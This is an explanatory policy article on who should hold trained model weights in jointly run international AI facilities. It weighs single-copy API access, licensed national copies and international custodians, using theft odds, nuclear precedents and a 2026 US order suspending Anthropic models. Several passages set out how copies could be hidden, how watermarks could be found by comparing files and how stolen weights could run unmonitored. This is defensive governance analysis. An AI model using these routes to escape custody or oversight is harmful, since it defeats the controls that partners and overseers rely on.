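# Custody of trained model weights in jointly run AI facilities

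## What joint training produces and why the weights are hard to bind

A jointly run AI facility is one or more data centres where several states decide together which AI models to train. So far such facilities exist only in proposals. Many of their proponents want to prevent a race in which one country builds a far more powerful system than anyone else has, and they write mostly about the training, including who pays for the chips, who votes and who can stop a run. Training produces a file containing the model's weights. A state with a copy of this file and enough chips can run and change the model without asking its partners. Custody of the file, meaning physical and cryptographic control over every copy, is therefore a separate problem from control of the training.

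### The file and what it costs to make

A large AI model is a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The network's weights are the numbers that determine the result. They start out random, so the untrained network produces gibberish. In training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of one), measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold what the model has learned, and together with the code to run them they make up the model.

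Training produces the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves or what it is good at. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs.

By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and inference about two. Training a model with one trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹, one twenty-thousandth as many. An answer of a thousand tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁵, so the training run uses as much arithmetic as sixty billion such answers. Many large models use only part of their weights for each token, which lowers all three figures but doesn't change the ratios between them. The fine-tuning ratio is only a rough guide, since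 developers can put a great deal of computation into the later stages of training, but lightly reworking a finished model takes little computation.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimated that a frontier training run, one that produces a model among the most capable of its time, cost $10 million to $100 million. That estimate includes only the share of the hardware's life that the run uses up. The cluster of chips typically costs about ten times as much as the run. Belfield expected the cost of a single run to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if the trend held.

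### What joint control is for

The argument for a joint facility is easiest to see between rivals. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that coming second in a race for militarily decisive AI could mean annihilation, so a country that falls behind has reason to attack before the leader finishes. Racing states also have less reason to work on keeping their systems under control. Disarmament would require giving up too much, because the models with military uses are the same ones that would speed up science and medicine. Neither side could trust a promise to share each new model, since the other might train a better one in secret and hand over an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint lab that both governments fund so heavily that it stays the best in the world. Each government then knows it has the most advanced models, because it gets them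 from that lab.

That reasoning depends on partners having some assurance that nobody is training something better elsewhere, and some way to object to what the joint lab trains. Belfield describes a technical way to object, called multiparty control, in which chips begin a training run only once every party has cryptographically approved the work. This is "akin to distributing a veto". Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give the leaders of all founding members kill switches for the data centres, and would have members ban frontier training outside the project. On paper, a veto and a ban together complete the bargain, because each partner can stop a run and none can get ahead by training alone.

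The proposals disagree about who the partners should be. Belfield proposes a project between the United States and its democratic allies, and thinks one with China is neither feasible nor desirable. He expects Washington to make the decisions after consulting the other members, which gives them much less power than a veto would. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) examines pooling the computing capacity of European and other "bridge powers", countries outside the United States and China, and focuses at least as much on reaching the frontier as on restraining anyone there. Allies presumably have less to fear from each other than Washington and Beijing do, but they still have to decide who keeps the model.

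### A veto over chips, and a product that is a file

The veto has force because frontier training is hard to hide. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list the properties that make chips a good target for regulation: large clusters are detectable, suppliers can refuse to sell to particular buyers, computing power is easy to measure, and very few firms make the hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that a data center typically has a capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The largest sites draw as much electricity as small cities, and Epoch AI follows their construction through satellite images and building permits. Few countries could supply the power for several such sites. Epoch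 AI estimates that 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the average load on the US grid and 90% of the average load on the UK's.

Inspection can also help detect secret training runs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that states could verify many agreements about AI without speculative advances in technology, though verifying some would require major investment in new equipment. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for human auditors inside the labs to watch for forbidden training runs. Even if some of the details are doubtful, a secret training run on the scale of a joint facility would be difficult to carry out.

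Very little of this carries over to the finished model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An unthrottled connection of one gigabit per second can transfer that in a little over two hours, which is why some designs cap outgoing data. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that weight files can run to terabytes but would still be trivial to copy for someone with unthrottled access. Sastry and colleagues contrast chips with trained models, which are easy to share and can be used by one person without taking anything away from another's use. Goldstein and Salib see this as an advantage because a leader can bring a rival up to its level at almost no cost. A partner could also make an unauthorized copy at almost no cost.

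The US government has already received a model this way. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security carried the weights of the company's o3 model into Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Keating (2026), *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, as excerpted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that August that its Venado supercomputer was running o3 on a classified network. The delivery was authorised and guarded, but it shows that a model's weights can be carried by hand.

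Belfield compares the distribution of a jointly trained model to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations while inspectors watch for diversion. The comparison helps in deciding where to station inspectors, but it is misleading about what they could count. Diverted uranium leaves the stock short, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so neither an inventory nor an examination of the weights would reveal it afterwards. Access logs or a guard may catch the act of copying.

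### What a partner stands to gain

Suppose the model is finished and one partner is deciding whether to keep to the agreement. B is the value of its share in this model and in those the facility will train later. L is what it loses if the others catch it cheating, through expulsion from the project, sanctions, and perhaps a renewed race. I is the insurance value of having a private copy of the weights in case the agreement collapses, and G is what the partner can gain by using that copy in secret. The chance of discovery is p₁ if the copy sits idle and a higher p₂ if the partner uses it.

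| Choice | Expected payoff | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | B | Whether the project keeps delivering, and whether the other partners comply |
| Take a copy and keep it idle | B + I − p₁L | Detection of the removal; how soon the model is outdated |
| Take a copy and use it | B + I + G − p₂L | Detection of the use; chips outside the facility; how soon the model is outdated |

A partner gains by taking an idle copy when I is greater than p₁L, and by going on to use it when G is greater than (p₂ − p₁)L. These sums are crude, but they show that taking an idle copy is harder to deter than using one. A drive in a safe draws no power and needs no chips, so there is almost nothing to detect once the file is out. If the chance of discovery is one in a hundred, the penalty must be more than a hundred times the insurance value of the copy to deter a partner that weighs only these payoffs.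 Deterrence is harder still if a partner believes the others already hold private copies, because it will then place a higher value on having its own. If the others discover a copy, they can punish the partner that took it, but they would struggle to confirm that it had deleted every copy.

Using the copy is riskier because the model has to run somewhere, and how much riskier depends on what the other partners can see. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say inference is difficult to monitor because inspectors have to know about every running copy. A data centre that does ordinary commercial work could presumably run a stolen model as well, and the two workloads would look much alike from outside.

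G also depends on the chips a partner controls outside the facility. According to the Carnegie Endowment, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, and the biggest US technology companies were set to spend some $670 billion on more of them in 2026. The United States could run a private copy on a very large scale. New Zealand, which Forethought's plan lists as a founding member, would get far less out of the same copy. To address this kind of gap, Goldstein and Salib ask the two rival countries to split their inference chips roughly equally, noting that a model is of little use to a country with 10,000 times less computing power than the other. But this would also guarantee that both partners own the chips to run a copy secretly. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which Washington and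 Beijing agree to delay superintelligence, one commenter raised the same worry about a highly efficient algorithm known to both governments. Each could run it on covert hardware, and it is not obvious what would then keep the deal stable.

Both I and G shrink as the model ages. Belfield expects the partners to decide on a new generation of chips, cluster and model roughly every one to two years. If they keep to that pace, a stolen copy soon falls behind the models the thief could have had by staying in, so the threat of expulsion is effective. If they use their vetoes to slow training, which is the main aim for some of them, the stolen copy stays near the frontier for longer. A joint facility that slows AI therefore makes theft from it more rewarding. The thief can also keep improving its copy while the others wait.

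### Three ways to defect

Taking a copy in secret is only one kind of breach. The host state can also seize the model, a partner's staff can remove it, and a partner can misuse a copy it lawfully holds.

The host country could seize the weights without smuggling them out, because the building, the police and the power lines are all on its territory. Belfield would place the clusters in the United States and have the American national security community run their physical, cyber and personnel security, which would protect the weights well against everyone except the United States. *5 Plan A Scenarios*, a forum post by an Anthropic employee, considers a single shared site modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. It predicts that such a site would be easy to monitor but hard to govern, and that its location would be a difficult issue because physical control would be so valuable. The other partners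 would probably know about a seizure within hours, but detection matters much less than whether the host can use what it seized, and the host would have both the weights and the chips.

Removal by staff is closer to ordinary espionage, except that staff have a reason to be in the building. AI Frontiers calls people the leakiest part of any security project. Belfield recalls Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. His case shows that staff from a partner state may be working for someone outside the partnership. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found neither data centres nor AI labs secure enough to stop a state from stealing model weights. Joint facilities would face the added difficulty of having staff who answer to different governments.

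A lawful holder can misuse the weights even when everyone knows where the file is and who has it. One of Belfield's options is to send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would be allowed to adapt the model and offer it to local users. Someone would have to monitor them for unauthorised copying and for fine-tuning that gives the model dangerous capabilities. Since the licence allows some fine-tuning, an inspector would have to distinguish it from the forbidden kind, which uses the same tools on the same machines.

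### Four positions on custody

Scher and Thiergart's work suggests keeping the weights inside a closely watched data centre. In a joint facility, that would mean one guarded copy, which the partners would query through a controlled interface. Goldstein and Salib would give each of the two countries a version of the model fine-tuned to its own politics and values. Forethought would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members, so that no country could use them alone. The sceptical position is that joint control of training settles little, because countries would then compete over who holds the finished model and what they turn it into.

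## Keeping the only copy in the facility and giving partners access

The simplest custody rule is to keep the only copy of the weights in the data centre that produced them and let partners query the model over a network. AI companies already sell access to their strongest models this way, through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software query a model running on someone else's machines. Governance researchers call this structured access. Belfield considers it for his allied project, with one central API for users in every participating country, and expects it to protect the weights better and reduce the risk of misuse.

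### The case for a single copy

Every holder of the weights has the whole model, so the file is only as safe as the worst-guarded copy. Suppose each site holding a copy has an independent 5% chance each year of having it stolen. With ten sites, the chance that at least one copy is stolen in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real sites' risks would not be independent, since many would run the same software with the same flaws. Some sites would also be less well guarded than others, and a thief can pick the weakest.

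The partners may also want to know what the model is being used for. To make that possible, Scher and Thiergart want every known copy to run with the agreed oversight, but this achieves little if another copy is running elsewhere without it. Chips could in principle have built-in restrictions that stop them from running unapproved models, but nearly every AI chip in the world would need them, and in late 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that this was two to six years away. They thought that confining the weights to the training site, or to a few sites, would take one to five years. They suggest that strong security around the weights "may be the only chance to monitor inference".

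A central operator can also repair a model after release. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model made by the US company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The fix covered every user at once because every request passed through Anthropic's screening. If ten licensed holders had each run their own copy, all ten would have had to install the fix, and any of them could have kept the old version indefinitely.

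Anthropic was also running the same underlying model as two products. The public got Fable 5, which had strict safeguards, while a small group of vetted organisations in a cyber-defence programme called Project Glasswing got Mythos 5, which had fewer. A joint facility could likewise give a partner's hospitals one level of access and its cyber-defence agency another without moving the weights. The host would then be the only partner with a copy to misuse or hide, though any partner could still train its own model on the shared model's answers.

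### What partners give up

Keeping the only copy in the facility would have drawbacks for partners even if the host behaved perfectly. Belfield notes that running the model in several countries would be more efficient and would reduce delays for users, and that governments and companies may want the weights themselves. Scher and Thiergart suggest a partial remedy, which they call speculative. The monitored centre would run one small part of the network, perhaps a single layer, and partners would run the rest wherever they liked. Nobody could use the model without the centre as long as outsiders could not reconstruct the missing part, but that condition is hard to meet.

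Partners would also expose their questions to the facility's operator. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. A defence ministry would find such a rule awkward, though it is reasonable for a company worried about hackers. If a national cyber agency used the joint model to look for flaws in the software that runs its power grid, the operator's logs would reveal those flaws. Trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that run only code all sides have approved, might hide the queries. Scher and Thiergart, who consider using them to test models, warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Hiding the queries from the operator would also hide them from the inspectors, unless the screening software ran inside the sealed area too.

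### The host's advantage

A more serious worry is that the partners will pay for a model and the host will keep it. Belfield proposes putting the clusters in the United States because it has the energy, companies and security services, and would lead the coalition. He argues that spreading them over several countries would cost more, weaken information security, and make it harder to show outsiders that no secret training run was under way. He compares the arrangement to the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led programme that built the F-35, in which allies share the costs and get limited access while the United States gets the new capabilities first. He also concedes that Washington may not want to share access to advanced AI with anyone.

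Scher and Thiergart say that confinement requires security that holds against insiders working for the country that operates the data centre, and that other governments must be able to verify this. That condition would be hard to meet under this arrangement. If American agencies vet the staff, guard the doors and watch the network, the partners are relying on people who work for the US government to protect the model from that government. Scher and Thiergart also advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because inspection there would be much harder.

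A host that turns on its partners can withhold the model or seize it. Seizure means taking the weights out of joint control, retraining them for national purposes and running them on whatever chips the host owns. Withholding is much easier. The host can close the partners' accounts, or it can keep them open but supply an older version, ration requests and tighten the filters. A partner might take months to establish that the host was deliberately giving it worse service.

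The threat of losing access may be enough to sway a partner. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that powerful states could use shared access to AI to press weaker ones into policies against their interests. A partner that has rebuilt its tax office or air defences around the joint model would hesitate to oppose the host, even on an unrelated issue.

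### The Mythos order of June 2026

Anthropic released two models on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received an order to suspend access by every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody that evening.

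Officials gave more than one reason for the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in it that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic objected that the letter lacked specifics. It traced the order to the bypass Amazon had found, and its own tests showed that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an unnamed official said the model had to stay locked down until the US government had hardened its own national security systems. On that reasoning, allies with equally vulnerable networks would wait until the United States had protected itself.

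The order of restoration followed the same priorities. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for US-based organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

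Europe waited longer for access. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only about three months after the offer, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By then there was a newer version, 5.1, which the agency did not get. Anthropic itself reportedly decided not to give Britain's AI Security Institute version 5.1 for pre-release testing either, although similar American bodies got it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

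Mythos 5 was a company's model, and no foreign government had paid to train it or held a treaty right to use it. The episode is therefore weak evidence on whether the United States would break a treaty with partners who had helped pay for a model. It is better evidence of what a host can do. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day, under threat of criminal and civil penalties. Export control specialists told Reuters that the rules do not cover remote access to a model, and one said the Commerce Department had never used this power before. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked the department which laws it was relying on and what evidence it had. These objections did not keep the models running in the meantime. A partner government with a sound legal case would presumably also have had to argue it without the model.

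The order covered foreign employees, so an order in the same terms at a joint facility could shut a partner's engineers out of the system they were helping to run. It also hurt Americans, because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to the government within two days in support of the company, and the controls lasted 18 days. A joint facility would probably give each partner its own accounts, so the host could cut off the foreigners and go on using the model without American customers complaining.

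Allied governments reacted in different ways, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Some researchers took the episode as an argument for joint development. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point out that Europe gets its strongest cyber capability from a private company, under a licence that a foreign government can withdraw. They want mid-sized countries to pool their resources and build their own frontier models, which would also give those countries a say in training and testing. They write that such a partnership would guarantee its members access to its models. But if the partnership kept only one copy of the weights, that copy would have to be on some member's territory. Sweden might then rely on France, for example, instead of the United States, which may well be an improvement but would not guarantee Sweden access.

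### The wartime precedent

Britain and Canada contributed to a joint wartime atomic project and then lost access to its results. In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which merged the British atomic programme with the much larger American one. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian oversaw the work. Britain sent leading physicists to Los Alamos, while Canada supplied uranium and hosted a joint laboratory in Montreal. The terms already favoured the United States, since Churchill let the American president decide what share of the post-war industrial benefits Britain would get.

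Belfield describes the two countries as excluded from decision-making. That is a little too strong for the war years, because Britain formally consented in July 1945 to the use of the bomb against Japan, but it is fair for the period that followed. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in a private note of September 1944 that full cooperation would continue after the war until both sides chose to end it. But in August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which barred the government from sharing atomic information with any foreign country. Almost nobody in Congress knew about the secret Quebec Agreement, so most legislators did not realise that the United States was breaking a bargain.

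Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. In January 1948 it gave up its right of consent over American use of the bomb and regained a limited exchange of information in return. The Americans also wanted uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, half of which was then going to Britain. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested hydrogen bombs. Ore and British weapons influenced Washington more than the agreements signed in 1943 and 1944.

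A partner government with only API access would be worse placed than Britain was after the Manhattan Project, because British scientists came home from Los Alamos knowing a good deal about how to build a bomb. After five years of access, the partner would know how to use the model but very little about how to make one, unless its own engineers had worked on the training.

### Treaty guarantees

Countries could write the right of access into a treaty. The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. This would improve on the situation in June 2026, because a company cannot promise that its government won't interfere. A public treaty, ratified by the legislature, would also avoid the secrecy that helped undo the Quebec Agreement.

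The host could still withdraw from a treaty. In American courts a later statute prevails over a conflicting earlier treaty, so Congress could openly override an agreement with partners, as it did unknowingly in 1946. Dennis and colleagues observe that international commitments often lack strong enforcement, and give the example of foreign aid. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 exceeded that target. A host that broke a treaty would lose reputation and face whatever penalties the partners had agreed. That prospect may hold back an undecided host, but the treaty has no further effect once the host has accepted those consequences.

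The penalty is more convincing if the partners control something the host needs. Belfield argues that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and above all Taiwan supply essential parts of the chip industry, and that allies excluded from an American project could put those resources into one of their own. He regards a rival project as a poor second best, partly because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence. Withholding chips would also be a slow penalty, because it would set back the host's next cluster but the host could still use its existing chips to run the model it had just taken.

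### Spreading the sites

The idea of spreading facilities so that no host gains too much by seizing one comes from the same months as the McMahon Act. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then US under-secretary of state, published a plan drafted largely by a panel under David Lilienthal whose members included Robert Oppenheimer. Under the plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The panel accepted that a government could send troops into the plants on its territory, so it proposed distributing the plants among countries. A state that seized the plants it hosted would get only a fraction of the world's capacity, and the seizure would alert other countries in time to respond before that state could make bombs. The authority was never created, because the Soviet Union rejected the revised plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the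 United Nations that June.

The reasoning applies much better to chips than to weights. If four partners each host a quarter of the facility's chips and a full copy of the model, and one seizes its site, the other three still have the model and three-quarters of the chips. With a single site, they would have nothing. This arrangement protects partners well against a host that wants to cut them off, but the state that seizes its site still gets the entire model. It can use a running copy of the weights the same day, whereas a stolen enrichment plant took months to yield a weapon.

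The host's chips outside the facility also matter. Suppose the facility has a total capacity of 1 unit and the United States has 10 units in data centres elsewhere. If Washington seized a quarter of the facility, it could run the model on 10.25 units, against 0.75 for the other three plus whatever they owned at home. With a single American site, the figures would be 11 and zero, so spreading the facility helps, but the result is still far from the balance Lilienthal's panel wanted. A gap that wide is plausible, since Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI computing capacity of the United States, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey. Partners with similar numbers of chips would be much more evenly matched.

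Several sites could also share the training, though nobody has shown this at full scale. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model of 1.3 billion weights took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate locations. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey are more hopeful. They report that techniques developed since 2023 let data centres in different countries work on one training run, although the newest have not been demonstrated on the largest models. But each site that runs the finished model needs the weights, so every additional host loses some of the security of keeping a single copy.

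### An international custodian

The remaining proposal is to transfer custody from national staff to an international body, which would employ the guards and engineers, hold the passwords and answer to all the partners. Governments have considered international custody before and backed away. Belfield notes that Eisenhower first proposed an international bank with custody of fissile material, but the result was the International Atomic Energy Agency.

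A custodian would be most useful against covert cheating. Its staff could see whether partners were getting the current version, whether anyone had loosened the host's filters, and whether a large file had left the building. They could also refuse an improper instruction, where a national contractor would face prosecution, but only if they had immunity from the host's law. Otherwise, an order like the one of June 2026 would apply to them too. They could raise the alarm and slow a seizure, but they could not hold the building against the host's police or stop the host from cutting the power. Stopping the host from using what it seized would require physical safeguards, such as kill switches on the chips or a decryption key split among the partners.

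The risk that the host will seize the model depends partly on which country it is. Scher and Thiergart want a data centre that all sides trust, where samples of each country's AI work could be re-run. They suggest that it might have to be newly built in a neutral country, with years of collaboration to make sure that no supplier had hidden a back door in the hardware. The same kind of site could hold the weights. A small neutral state with few chips of its own would gain less from seizing the model than the United States would, and would suffer more from angering its partners. But it would also be less able to stop a large power from taking the model by force.

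The custodian could keep a second copy in another country, encrypted and not running. If the host shut the partners out, they could load the copy onto other machines and keep using the model, provided they owned enough chips to make that worthwhile. This would work even if the host had already decided to defect, because it does not need the host's cooperation. It would not stop the host from using its own copy, and it would add another site to guard. If each site had a 5% risk of theft a year, the combined annual risk would be almost 10%.

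## Giving every partner a copy

If each partner runs the model on its own machines, the host cannot cut anyone off. Several countries then hold the weights, and each can use or change them without asking the others. The people most willing to accept this come from countries that would otherwise have to buy AI from abroad.

### What partners want a copy for

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that bridge powers, or mid-sized countries, face a choice between dependency and weakness. Its 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If such a country builds its economy on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy its data, degrade the service or cut it off, and the models carry the supplier's values. If the country holds back to avoid these risks, it falls behind in productivity and military power. Abecassis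 and colleagues worry most about government services, because citizens cannot opt out of services such as tax collection the way a company can change supplier.

They compare four options. Buying access to closed models is cheap at first, but the provider can refuse service. Openly released models reduce that dependence but lag behind the best models. A national champion is expensive and probably lags too. In their comparison, a multinational partnership reaches the frontier at a shared cost and guarantees its members access. This somewhat overstates the partnership's advantages, since it is still a plan and the other three options already exist.

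Abecassis and colleagues don't settle what "guaranteed access" means. In a note, they leave the founding members to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for all members, release them openly, or combine these options. They assume licensing only for illustration. But some of their other arguments lean towards local copies. Training is a large fixed cost that doesn't depend on how many users a country has, so it makes sense to pool it. The cost of inference grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. They expect national facilities to be able to handle inference and specialised fine-tuning separately, and they want domestic companies to concentrate on adapting the shared model. A company can do some of this adaptation through an API, but only within the limits its operator sets.

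Poorer countries have a similar motive. Dennis and colleagues call it technological self-determination, and describe a world in which most nations rely on foreign AI for growth and public services but have little influence over its development. A government that holds the weights can decide for itself what the model refuses to do, which languages to improve it in, and when to switch to a new version.

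Speed is a weaker reason. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between Paris and Virginia takes at least 60 milliseconds. Nobody reading a chatbot's answer would notice. An AI agent that sends a thousand requests, waiting for each reply before sending the next, would lose about a minute, and a live voice service might suffer more. But users only need a copy nearby, whoever guards it. The joint facility could run a server hall outside Paris with its own staff, and French users would get the same response times as from a copy held by France.

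The strongest reason to give every partner a copy is guaranteed use. An order like the one that switched off Mythos 5 in June 2026 would not stop a model already running on a partner's own machines. But the guarantee covers only the version the partner has. Belfield includes the American Trident missiles on Britain's nuclear submarines among his precedents for shared systems. Britain can fire them without asking Washington, but they come from a pool that the US Navy maintains in Georgia, so in the long run Britain depends on American goodwill. A partner with a copy of the weights would be in much the same position. It could keep using its current model through any quarrel, but would rely on the facility for newer ones. It would also need chips to run the model, and Abecassis and colleagues concede that in practice these would be American.

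### How licensed copies would work

Belfield's licensing option is the most specific version of the scheme. Once the joint cluster has trained the model, the project sends the weights over a secure system to a licensed company or public agency in each participating country. The licence holder fine-tunes the model for local uses and offers it through its own API. An international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), oversees the central project and the transfers, and monitors the licence holders for illicit copying and dangerous fine-tuning.

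Once the project has trained a model and moved on to newer hardware, it can sell or transfer the old chips to the licence holders. This deals with the objection that a copy is useless to a country with nothing to run it on. However, it also gives any licence holder that wants to misuse the model the chips to do so, in the same building as the weights.

If the licence holder is a public agency, it answers to its own government, which is the party the other partners are worried about. If it is a private company, it has some independence, but it can go bankrupt or change owners, and in a crisis it will obey the local police. The international agency could revoke a licence and ask the holder to delete its copy of the weights, but it would have no sure way to check that the holder had done so.

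Licence holders would also have to be very good at keeping secrets. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, and only the top two are meant to withstand attacks by states. He says those two levels would involve cramped, windowless rooms, a ban on personal devices, vetting of employees' finances and private lives, and official approval for trips to foreign conferences. He thinks companies would accept this only if their governments required it of them and their competitors. A joint project might manage it at one site in the desert, but a licence holder in each country would have to do so while also running a commercial service for hospitals and software developers.

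### Where the uranium comparison fails

Belfield's comparison with a plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations is worth testing carefully, because the IAEA has the best-developed methods for international custody, and most of them depend on physical facts about uranium.

An inspector at a fuel plant calculates the material unaccounted for, which is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing stock. If the result is well above the measurement error, the operator has to explain it. The IAEA's threshold of concern for low-enriched uranium is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. At 4.5% enrichment, that means about 1.7 tonnes of uranium, which is hard to lose by accident and even harder to carry out unnoticed.

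The same sum always comes to zero for weights. The licence holder starts the year with one file, receives none, ships none, and ends with one file. The figures would be the same if an engineer had copied the file in March. The inspector can compute a hash, a short number derived from the whole file, and check that it matches the approved version. A match proves that the authorised copy is present and unaltered, but not that it is the only copy. This check becomes laborious once the holder starts fine-tuning, because somebody has to register a new hash after every legitimate change.

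The IAEA faced a similar problem after the 1991 Gulf War, when its inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The agency then began to look much harder for material that states had not declared. One of its methods is to wipe surfaces and test the dust, since enrichment leaves particles that are difficult to clean away. Copying a file leaves no such particles, so the remaining options are to prevent copying by controlling the machines that can read the weights and the cables that leave the building.

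Uranium also gets used up. A power station replaces part of its fuel every year or two, so a supplier can punish a misbehaving customer by refusing the next delivery. A model doesn't wear out, so an expelled partner can run the last version it received for as long as it has working chips. The supplier can only withhold the next model, which is a weak punishment if the partners have agreed to slow down development.

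Model weights also differ from low-enriched reactor fuel in how much work it takes to misuse them. A state that wants a bomb has to enrich the fuel much further, which takes a plant full of centrifuges, but it needs no such plant to misuse the weights of a finished model. The facility could imitate low enrichment by sending out a weaker model, or one trained without the most dangerous material, but partners who paid for the best model in the world may not accept a lesser one. Fine-tuning also costs far less than centrifuges, and it is doubtful that any limit on it could be enforced.

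The facility could at least make leaks traceable. It could change each partner's weights very slightly, too little to affect the answers, so that a file found on the open internet could be traced to the partner whose copy leaked. Film studios similarly mark the copies they send to awards juries. The marks would deter partners from being careless with their copies or selling them. They would not reveal a copy that someone kept hidden, and two partners could locate the marks by comparing their files.

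### The odds of a leak

If each custodian again has an illustrative 5% chance per year of losing its copy, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of nine custodians loses its copy in a given year is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Over the two years that a model might stay near the frontier, the risk rises to about 10% for one custodian and 60% for nine.

Independence is the weakest assumption here, because the sites would share software and its flaws. If each site's own risk stays at 5%, shared flaws lower the chance of at least one leak, because more of the leaks happen together. If 2 of the 5 percentage points come from a common flaw that hits every site at once, the chance of at least one leak across nine sites falls from 37% to 26%. If 4 of the 5 points do, it falls to 13%. Partners would do better to find the single most secure design and all use it, since a leak from one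 site is as bad as leaks from all nine. This differs from the usual engineering practice for backup systems, which are made different from each other so that they don't all fail at once.

Unequal security has the opposite effect. Suppose eight custodians each have a 2% risk and the ninth has a 29% risk, which still averages 5%. The chance of at least one leak is then 40%, and the ninth custodian accounts for about two-thirds of the expected leaks.

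| Custodians | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| One, at 5% | 5% |
| Nine, each at 5%, independent | 37% |
| Nine, each at 5%, of which 2 points come from a common flaw | 26% |
| Nine, each at 5%, of which 4 points come from a common flaw | 13% |
| Eight at 2% and one at 29%, independent | 40% |
| Nine, each at 2%, independent | 17% |

Bringing the ninth custodian up to the standard of the others cuts the overall risk from 40% to 17%. Halving the risk at the other eight instead cuts the overall risk only to about 34%. The difference is greater if thieves concentrate on the easiest site. In that case, adding a very secure tenth partner would hardly change the risk, but adding a careless one could determine whether the weights are stolen.

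The rule for who gets a copy matters more than the number of copies, within reason. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that partners might scale licensing rights to what each member contributes in money, computing power, data or talent, roughly as CERN scales its members' payments. None of those contributions shows how well a country can protect the weights. A partnership that took the risk of theft seriously would require a security inspection before giving a member a copy, and would have to refuse some contributing members that failed.

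### Whether sharing spreads capability

Every partner that receives the weights can remove the safeguards, retrain the model and run it unmonitored, none of which it could do through an API. Each copy is also another that could be stolen. Dennis and colleagues list wider access to dangerous systems and a more intense race between developers among the main risks of sharing AI's benefits.

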